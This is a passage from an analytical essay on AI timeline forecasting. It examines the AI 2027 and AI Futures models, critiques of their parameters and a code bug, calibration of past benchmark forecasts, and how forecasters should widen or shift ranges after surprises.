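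| Doubling time | about 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |

The model also takes the shape of the trend as an input. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. Lifland fixed the size of the change at 10% instead of giving it a range.

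This choice matters more than the very wide range for the required horizon. The table uses a first doubling of 4.5 months and leaves out both the last input above and any research speedup from AI.

| Case | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-month required | 9 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 work-years required | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
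| 1,200 work-years required | 23 | 104 months | 41 months |
| 10 work-years required, starting from 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

With a constant doubling time, going from the bottom to the top of the 80% interval for the required horizon adds about five years. With shrinking doublings, it adds only 13 months, because even infinitely many doublings would take 45 months in total. Nearly half the runs used shrinking doublings, and they produced most of the early dates. The early percentiles therefore depended mainly on the first doubling time, the 45% weight on shrinking doublings and the fixed 10% shrinkage per doubling, although a reader would have guessed from the stated ranges that the required horizon mattered most.

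The last row of the table is based on an objection from titotal, the blogger who explained the error in the LEAP survey. He complained that the model soon reached an infinite time horizon however short the starting horizon was. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. The reply is sensible, but it means these inputs can't be varied one at a time.

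The reply also defends giving substantial weight to shrinking doublings. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. The AI Futures Project now thinks 45% was too low. But this argument doesn't determine how quickly the doublings shrink. Lifland later tried to estimate that rate from his own coding experience. Comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks suggested that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years suggested 30%. Applied from the start, those rates would put the ceiling at 64 and 15 months respectively.

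### Structure against stated ranges

titotal's broader criticism was that the data could not support so elaborate a model. He fitted two curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the past about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other reached only a few months. No range on the parameters of the first curve would include the second. The AI Futures Project agreed that many different lines fit the data.

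Lifland revised the model in May 2025, partly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. His estimates of how each change affected the simpler version make it possible to compare structure with ranges. These were the largest:

| Change | Type | Effect on the median |
|---|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns to research | Structure | 13 months later |
| Shrinking doublings can begin later, and become likelier at long horizons | Structure | 5 months later |
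| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | Range | 3 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shrink | Range | 1 month later |

The code also had a bug. The model assumed that AI would increasingly speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. Lifland intended a 1.87-fold speed-up at the halfway point in a typical run, but the code used 3.06. Fixing this alone moved the median nine months later.

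All the corrections together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The original 80% interval, from October 2025 to 2039, was wide enough that the new median fell well within it. But someone deciding what to do before 2028 would have relied on the 55%, which had no interval. titotal thought the model severely understated its uncertainty despite the wide 80% interval, and the AI Futures Project accepted this "to some extent".

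### How a wide range can produce early dates

The second version of the model, which Lifland preferred, first estimated when AI would master a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench. It then added the time needed to cross seven gaps between that point and a superhuman coder, such as learning to work without automatic feedback. Lifland and Jurkovic sampled the gap lengths with a correlation of 0.7, since treating them as independent would have made the forecast falsely precise. One gap covered obstacles nobody had listed. Lifland gave it a median of 5.5 months, while forecasters from FutureSearch gave it 14.7 months.

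For the time-horizon gap, the model used a new doubling time, with an 80% interval of 0.5 to 18 months. The forecasters had widened the original interval of 2.5 to 9 months because they were unsure how the trend would change. A reader pointed out that this makes very early dates more likely. At Lifland's median inputs, the gap is about five doublings:

| Doubling time | Median | Mean | Chance that five doublings take under six months |
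|---|---|---|---|
| Original interval | 4.7 months | 5.4 months | 0.3% |
| Lower median, original relative spread | 3 months | 3.4 months | 3% |
| Wider interval | 3 months | 8.0 months | 26% |

The wider interval makes the average doubling slower but a very fast doubling far more likely. Most of the 26% comes from the extra width rather than the lower median. Someone who widens a range to express doubt about fast progress may therefore raise the probability of the fastest outcomes.

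Replacing the log-normal curve, which the reader blamed, with the inverse Gaussian they suggested would make little difference. An inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance has a 10th percentile of 0.44 months and a 90th of 18.7. It would be better to check whether a doubling time really has a one-in-ten chance of being under two weeks. If it doesn't, the forecaster should raise the lower end and leave the upper end alone.

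### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both versions with the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. At each step the model calculates how much research gets done from the human coders, AI coders and computing power for experiments. This research improves software, with diminishing returns. Better software and more training compute make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more of the coding. Once AI has taken over coding, the same loop improves its research taste.

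With median parameters and shrinking doubling times, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and the new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of the five years to a smaller speed-up from AI before the milestone, and about one year each to the need for compute to run experiments, slower growth in compute and staff, and other parameter changes. Much the same people built both models, eight months apart, yet the new model's full simulation gave only a 9% chance of a superhuman coder before the old model's median date.

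### Kwa's eight parameters

Thomas Kwa of METR found the AI Futures Model hard to understand and too sensitive to the time horizon, so he built a model with eight parameters. If S is the efficiency of AI software, it improves at the rate

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

Here L is human research labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so at f = 0.5 each remaining task gets twice as many people. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and compute help, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. As C × S grows, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

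Kwa's median date for AI doing 99% of AI research is in 2032. In December 2025, Lifland's version of the AI Futures Model gave late 2030 for an Automated Coder (AC). The milestones differ, but the dates are close enough for Kwa to call the larger model's conclusions "fairly robust to simplifications". His model leaves out shrinking doublings and research taste, so an early-2030s date doesn't depend on either.

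It is much weaker evidence about the tails. Kwa drew his inputs independently from triangular distributions, which give no probability to values outside fixed limits. He let f vary from 25% to 50% for January 2026, which corresponds to a research speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. Estimates of the coding speed-up that year ranged from 1.04 times in a METR study to 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The two models also share assumptions, because Kwa took many of his values from other timeline models and chose his compute projection after 2030 to approximate the AI Futures Model's.

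Kwa found that superhuman AI researchers would arrive after 2036 only if returns diminished rapidly and automation was slow. He concluded that every reasonable model would put their arrival before 2036, barring a stall in progress or a deliberate slowdown. Most of a late tail would come from those two exceptions, and the model assigns them no probability.

### The August 2026 forecasts

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had also become wary of relying on the time horizon, because it was unclear what horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland and colleagues added two other ways of estimating how far off AC is, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding.

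A simple version of the coding method assumes that if AI makes programmers u times as fast, the excess u − 1 grows exponentially until u reaches the level expected of an AC. Kokotajlo's medians for the three inputs were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and a required speed-up of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from a speed-up of 1.04, which he treated as roughly a lower bound, takes 44 months with the same doubling time. Starting from the speed-up of 4 in Anthropic's survey, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, takes nine months.

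The three methods use different data, so their agreement deserves some weight, and it made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But each method sets only the capability that an AC requires, and the rest of the model is the same in all three. The same people also chose the parameters for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple coding method before he set his inputs for the full one.

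Each forecaster then adjusted the model's output:

- **Kokotajlo** mostly accepted it. He moved AC one month earlier because events were unfolding at about 75% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, which implies mid-2027.
- **Halstead** lowered the chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, as well as making the cut for 2035 described earlier. He thought progress might slow if AI's judgement and alignment improved more slowly than its technical skill.
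- **Lifland** moved his dates later for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages, though by less than he had with the AI 2027 model because this one was better tested.

The resulting medians run from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland), while the 90th percentiles run from April 2030 to October 2070. Much of that forty-year gap reflects how much each forecaster trusted the model. Halstead's median of January 2029 and his later percentiles imply a hazard of 20% a year during 2029, 13% a year from 2030 to 2035 and less than 5% a year from 2035 to 2050. If the 13% had continued, his 90th percentile would have been 2040 instead of 2050. The extra decade comes from a belief that if AC hasn't arrived by 2035, something the model omits is probably holding it back.

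Lifland expected unknown mistakes to cause delay because of his experience with the AI 2027 model. He had moved its date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030 by instinct, and he later judged that 2030 looked more accurate. That is only one case, and in April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's AC median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In 2025, FutureSearch's forecasters, like Lifland, had set their median later than their model's, at 2033 instead of 2032. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* lists their reasons, including government intervention and the chance that leading labs would stumble or have other priorities. Such reasons are easier to check than a general allowance for error, because one can ask how likely each event is and how long a delay it would cause.

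### The chance that an argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula for the general allowance. They were writing about disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Let X be the event and A the hypothesis that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

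A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and X has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the probability of X, a thousand times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues divide soundness into an adequate theory, an adequate model based on it, and correct calculations. For the AI 2027 forecast, the theory was that the time horizon measures how close AI is to automating coding. The model included the 10% shrinkage, and the calculations included the bug. Ord and colleagues suggest a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation, partly because hospitals get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. At one in a thousand, a program with 300 independent calculations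 has a 26% chance of at least one mistake.

They call a model adequate if it is precise enough for the question. A timeline model can therefore be adequate for the median but not for the 90th percentile, so its chance of failure depends on which estimate one needs. Errors in published timeline models can be large. The AI 2027 bug moved the median by nine months, and the AI Futures Project believes that correcting some key parameters in Davidson's earlier takeoff model would move its median from about 2040 to about 2030.

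### A 10% chance of failure

Suppose a model gives a log-normal distribution for the wait until AC, with a median of 3 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 6 years. The forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong. If it is, they would use a fallback distribution with a median of 20 years and an 80% interval of 4 to 100 years.

| | Model alone | With a 10% chance of failure |
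|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Median | 3 years | 3.2 years |
| 90th percentile | 6 years | 8.5 years |
| 95th percentile | 7.3 years | 20 years |
| Chance of more than 20 years | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 20 |

The chance that the model is wrong barely affects the first half of the forecast, but it accounts for more than 99% of the probability beyond 20 years. Refining the model's parameters would hardly change that part of the tail.

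The chance that the model is wrong can also account for most of the probability in the early tail. This model gives AC a 1 in 2,200 chance of arriving within six months. If the fallback gave that a 10% chance, perhaps because the model omits a possible breakthrough, the combined chance would be about 1%. Ord and colleagues accept that allowing for a possible flaw doesn't always raise the estimated probability of an event. It does when the original estimate is extremely low, because almost any alternative is higher.

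The obvious objection is that the fallback is arbitrary. Nobody has data on when AC arrives in worlds where this model fails. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* makes a related complaint about arguments that assign a small but important probability to an implausible claim without new evidence, and calls such numbers "manufactured". Choosing a different median for the fallback, with the same relative spread, does change the late percentiles a great deal:

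| Median of the fallback | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | Chance of more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.5 years | 12 years | 3% |
| 20 years | 8.5 years | 20 years | 5% |
| 50 years | 10 years | 50 years | 8% |
| Never | none | none | 10% |

The objection holds for the 95th percentile, which depends almost entirely on the fallback. It is weaker against the claim that the tail matters, because in every row a wait of more than 20 years is at least 100 times as likely as under the model alone. Leaving out the fallback amounts to claiming that the model can't fail. A forecaster who can't justify any fallback can still say that the chance of a wait beyond 20 years is between 0.02% and about 10%, whatever happens when the model fails. A base rate like Davidson's, which doesn't depend on the model, can narrow this range.

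Ord and colleagues also recommend finding a second argument whose flaws would be independent of the first's. If two models each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1%. But if they share inputs, as Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model do, one is more likely to fail when the other does. If the second fails in 60% of the cases where the first does, the chance that both fail is 6% rather than 1%.

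## Whether past forecasts were wide enough

The 10% chance of model failure in the last example was a guess. A forecaster can check such guesses against how often earlier forecasts missed and by how much. Only short-term forecasts can be checked so far, and most concern benchmark scores or revenue, not milestones such as Automated Coder (AC).

### How to test a range

Coverage alone doesn't show what is wrong with a set of intervals. Suppose two forecasters give many 80% intervals, and only 60% of outcomes fall inside them in each case. If errors are normally distributed, the misses might look like this:

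| Fault | Outcomes below the interval | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre one standard deviation too low | 1% | 60% | 39% |
| Right centre, but the interval should be 1.5 times as wide | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The forecaster whose centre is too low could reach 80% coverage by making every interval 44% wider, but nearly all the remaining misses would still be on the high side. Moving the centre up would fix both the coverage and the one-sided misses without widening the intervals.

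When there are few intervals to check, it helps to record the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome fell. A calibrated forecaster's percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100. If they cluster near 100, the forecasts are centred too low. If they cluster at both ends, the ranges are too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, as Roodman found for his growth model, the ranges are too wide.

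Both tests assume that each question is an independent trial. Suppose a calibrated forecaster predicts five benchmark scores and all five come in above the median. If the forecast errors are independent, the chance of that is 1 in 32, or 3%. The chance rises to 1 in 6 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 1 in 2 if one underlying improvement drives all five scores. Adding forecasters doesn't help, because a thousand people who predict the same five scores are still tested on only five outcomes.

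### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks. The best score on one of them, a collection of competition problems called MATH, was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. On a log-odds scale, which accounts for scores being limited to between 0% and 100%, the score rose almost four times as far as they expected.

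Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that two of the four outcomes fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the questions were independent, a calibrated group would miss at least two about 5% of the time. Three scores were higher than forecast, while progress on the fourth, resisting deliberately misleading images, was slower than forecast. These results are some evidence that the ranges were too narrow as well as centred too low, but four questions is a very small sample.

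In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts exchanged arguments for four months, with prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. One question asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level coding problems and learn a difficult Atari game quickly. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval of 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with an interval of 2029 to 2097.

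The superforecasters' interval spans 85 years but allows only a 5% chance of arrival before 2035. An interval can be very wide and still leave too little probability in the early tail. Discussion reduced the spread of the superforecasters' medians by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. The superforecasters' growing agreement did not indicate accuracy on the questions that have since resolved. In a 2025 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that they had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with 8.6% from the AI experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

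Some answers also depended heavily on the wording. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly. Hadshar calls their views inconsistent. The survey's definition could be strict enough to explain the gap, but a forecaster who used only one of these numbers would get a very different distribution from someone who used the other.

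### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely did better at predicting benchmark results. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI soon, predicted results for the end of 2025.

| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
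| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualized | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

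Two of the benchmark medians were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. That is a good record for the medians, helped by OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% while the survey was still open. The comparison doesn't show whether the forecasts were wide enough, because it compares the outcomes with medians rather than intervals. Epoch AI also notes that scores on the five benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because they measure one underlying ability, so they amount to fewer than five independent tests.

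The forecasters did worse outside benchmarks. Many expected AI revenue to grow two- or threefold, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to support a strong conclusion, but good benchmark forecasts don't guarantee good forecasts of AI's effects.

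The highest possible score on RE-Bench was about 1.82, but a few respondents forecast higher scores. Forecasters can rule out such values by checking the benchmark's maximum score, without making any judgment about AI.

### Who was too slow

Todd compared several groups' forecasts, including his own, with progress up to October 2026:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
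| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd found that events the leaders expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. That error is small in months, but the wait was up to three times as long as forecast. If that ratio held for a three-year forecast, the event might take nine years. Leaders also tend to name a date without a range, so their record is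 little help in deciding how wide a forecast should be.

So far, three outcomes have fallen within the intervals of Todd's own formal forecasts, and two have fallen outside. That is not poor coverage if he meant his intervals to contain half of the outcomes, as most intervals in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) are meant to. But in both misses he predicted much slower progress than occurred, which suggests that his central estimates were wrong. His 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 also erred towards slow progress.

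He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Over 18 months, METR's 197-day doubling time gives 2.8 doublings and its 89-day doubling time gives 6.2. A narrow range around the midpoint of 4.5 would miss both. A mixture of two forecasts, one for each trend, would have covered what happened, even with the same median.

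### Two forecasts of the time horizon

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

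A simple extrapolation would have given a higher forecast. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, growth at METR's 129-day doubling time gives 5.9 hours by the end of December, almost exactly the 6 hours that Todd predicted. The old doubling time of 197 days gives 3.7 hours, close to the experts' median. Most panelists therefore forecast roughly as if progress had not sped up since 2023. The error looks larger given METR's delay in testing. Mythos Preview already existed when many panelists answered, so medians of 3 to 3.5 hours implied almost no further progress that year.

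The year isn't over, but the medians look far too low. Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September from general capability scores; METR did not measure it. Even a quarter of that would be about twice the experts' median. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours and doubling every 129 days gives about 13 hours by the end of December.

The panel's longer forecast looks worse. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030. Starting from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, that implies 1.2 doublings in four years, or more than three years per doubling. Many panelists probably answered the two questions separately, without working out the growth rate between them, though some may have expected a severe slowdown.

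These results test only the centre of each forecast, because the published figures are medians. Cotra, however, gave a range in January 2026 for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of that year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of 40. By March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

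Cotra's 60% range was also too narrow to account for measurement error. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If measurement errors are log-normal, errors of that size alone produce a 60% range whose top is about 2.9 times its bottom. The top of Cotra's range was only 2.7 times its bottom, and her range also had to cover her uncertainty about the models. A forecast of a published measurement should also allow for error in the measurement.

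That error has grown as models have improved. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Horizon estimates also depend on method, and ErnestScribbler found that allowing for human experts' failed attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. A correction of that size would lift Mythos Preview's 3.1-hour horizon above all three LEAP medians.

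### The November 2026 surprise

Kokotajlo's August version of the AI Futures Project's model, the most aggressive of the three authors' versions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimate that AI was contributing a 1.7-fold speedup.

Three methods of estimating the date of AC agreed in August, but they all used the part of the model that contained this error, so their agreement was not evidence against it.

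The project responded by filtering the model's simulated histories:

1. Run the August model many times, with the same distributions for its parameters.
2. Record how much AI is speeding up progress in November 2026 in each run.
3. Discard the runs that do not match the 1.7-fold estimate.
4. Read the later milestones from the runs that remain.

This is Bayesian updating by simulation. The runs that remain tend to have parameters that favour fast progress, so the filter revises every parameter at once and keeps them consistent with each other. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in these runs is February 2027. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods:

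| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Model filtered to a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Same, also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 | later than February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of AI's research contribution per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
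| Exponential growth in the labour speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date for two reasons. It includes further acceleration as AI takes over more research, which the extrapolations of research taste, automation and staff reports leave out. It also usually gives AI better research taste in September 2026 than the research-taste extrapolation does. Also requiring runs to match the May figure makes the forecast later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most runs that match only the November figure.

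The dates in the table are central estimates, so their spread of about a year and a half is not an 80% interval. Most of them rely on recent evidence about one company. If that evidence overstates AI's contribution, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

Filtering has two weaknesses. If fewer than 4% of runs reach the required speed-up, a simulation of 10,000 runs leaves fewer than 400 to estimate the later dates from. Those runs also come from the edge of the parameter ranges, where there was least reason to check that the model behaves sensibly. More runs would reduce the sampling noise but would not fix the second problem.

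The other weakness of a strict filter is that it treats an uncertain estimate as exact. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3. If we treat the range from 1.3 to 3 as an 80% interval, and AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a log scale, the error in AI's contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.26 in natural logarithms. Suppose the runs fall into three groups, with shares that are invented for illustration, apart from the 4%.

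| AI speed-up in the run | Share before | Relative likelihood of an estimate of 1.7 | Share after weighting | Share after strict filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 70% | 0.25 | 44% | 0% |
| 1.35 | 26% | 0.68 | 45% | 0% |
| 1.7 | 4% | 1 | 10% | 100% |

Weighting each run by how well it explains the estimate raises the fastest group's share from 4% to 10%, while strict filtering raises it to 100%. Tadepalli's argument that AI deserves less of the credit would make the surprise even smaller. The right answer is probably between the weighted and filtered results, because METR's estimate is not the only evidence of acceleration. But the February date is best read as the model's prediction if the 1.7 figure is right.

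### What a surprise should change

Events with a 4% chance do happen, so a result that had a 4% chance under a model is not enough to reject that model. The result counts against the model only if it was more likely under another one. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% weight to model A, which puts a milestone 36 months away with a standard deviation of 10 months, and 10% to model B, which puts it 12 months away with a standard deviation of 5 months. A new result had a 4% chance under model A and a 40% chance under model B.

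By Bayes' rule, the new weights are proportional to 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 for A and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for B, so B's weight rises to 0.04/0.076 = 53%.

| Evidence | Weight on model B | Average wait | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surprise | 10% | 34 months | 12 months |
| After one surprise | 53% | 23 months | 14 months |
| After a second, independent surprise of the same kind | 92% | 14 months | 9 months |

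The first surprise moves the centre earlier and widens the forecast, because the forecaster no longer knows which model to believe. The second moves the centre earlier again but narrows the forecast. If B had also given the result a 4% probability, the weights would not have changed. The example holds each model's dates fixed, but in practice a forecaster would also revise each model's parameters.

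The AI Futures Project's April 2026 revision was a clear case for moving the centre of the forecast. The new measurements concerned particular inputs, fell within the range the forecasters had thought possible, and did not require Kokotajlo to distrust the model. He cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for AC from three years to one. The second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

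The November case is harder to classify. Lifland and colleagues looked for what their model had got wrong but could not reach strong conclusions. They had no fully specified model B to take the weight their model lost, so that weight should go to a vaguer alternative, and the forecast should become wider as well as earlier. Shifting the old distribution earlier without widening it would treat the model as having only one number wrong.

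### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Most of the recent errors were on the slow side, but *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event that *AI 2027* placed a year ahead would take about 18 months. The 65% figure comes from averaging categories of predictions, and averaging individual predictions instead gives 75%. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their overall figure to about 75% in July, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

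The scenario was close to its authors' modal forecast, not their median, so a pace below 100% doesn't by itself show that their distributions were too early. But some individual predictions missed by far more than the average suggests:

- A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum thread, pointed out that one curve in *AI 2027* showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes that August, and the record was still only 1.5 hours the following April.
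- In the project's own grading, AI had delivered 17% of the predicted speed-up in coding, as Second Thoughts notes.
- Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was about 2.3 hours.

According to Todd, however, revenue was ahead of the scenario, which had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. By November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario was therefore too fast on some measures and too slow on others. Misses in both directions are a stronger argument for wider ranges than any number of misses in one direction. A forecaster who had moved every prediction later after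 the February grading would have been wrong in November.

### Why this record says little about late tails

Most scored forecasts concern tasks that a computer can check, and AI companies can train their models most easily on those same tasks. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that need more judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. If work of this kind delays a milestone, forecasters may have underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise and still be predicting the milestone too early.

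It is hard to predict how much AI's time horizon differs between kinds of task. A Redwood Research forecaster expected the horizon to be about four times as long on large, easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks, but Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that it was around 20 times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it was a half to a third as long as on METR's. These figures imply a 40- to 60-fold gap between the two kinds of software work, or more than five doublings. A forecaster could therefore predict METR's measurements perfectly and still be years off on a milestone that depends on tasks like those inside AI companies.

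In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. Short-term accuracy was therefore no reason to prefer one group's late tail over the other's.

Evidence about the late tail will come mainly from whether milestones arrive. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of AC by April 2030, and Lifland gave slightly more than 50%. If AC has arrived by then, that will favor Kokotajlo's distribution over Lifland's by only about 1.8 to 1. If it hasn't, that will favor Lifland's by about 5 to 1, because he gave that outcome nearly 50% and Kokotajlo gave it 10%. Nobody can check Lifland's 90th percentile, October 2070, until forty years after that.
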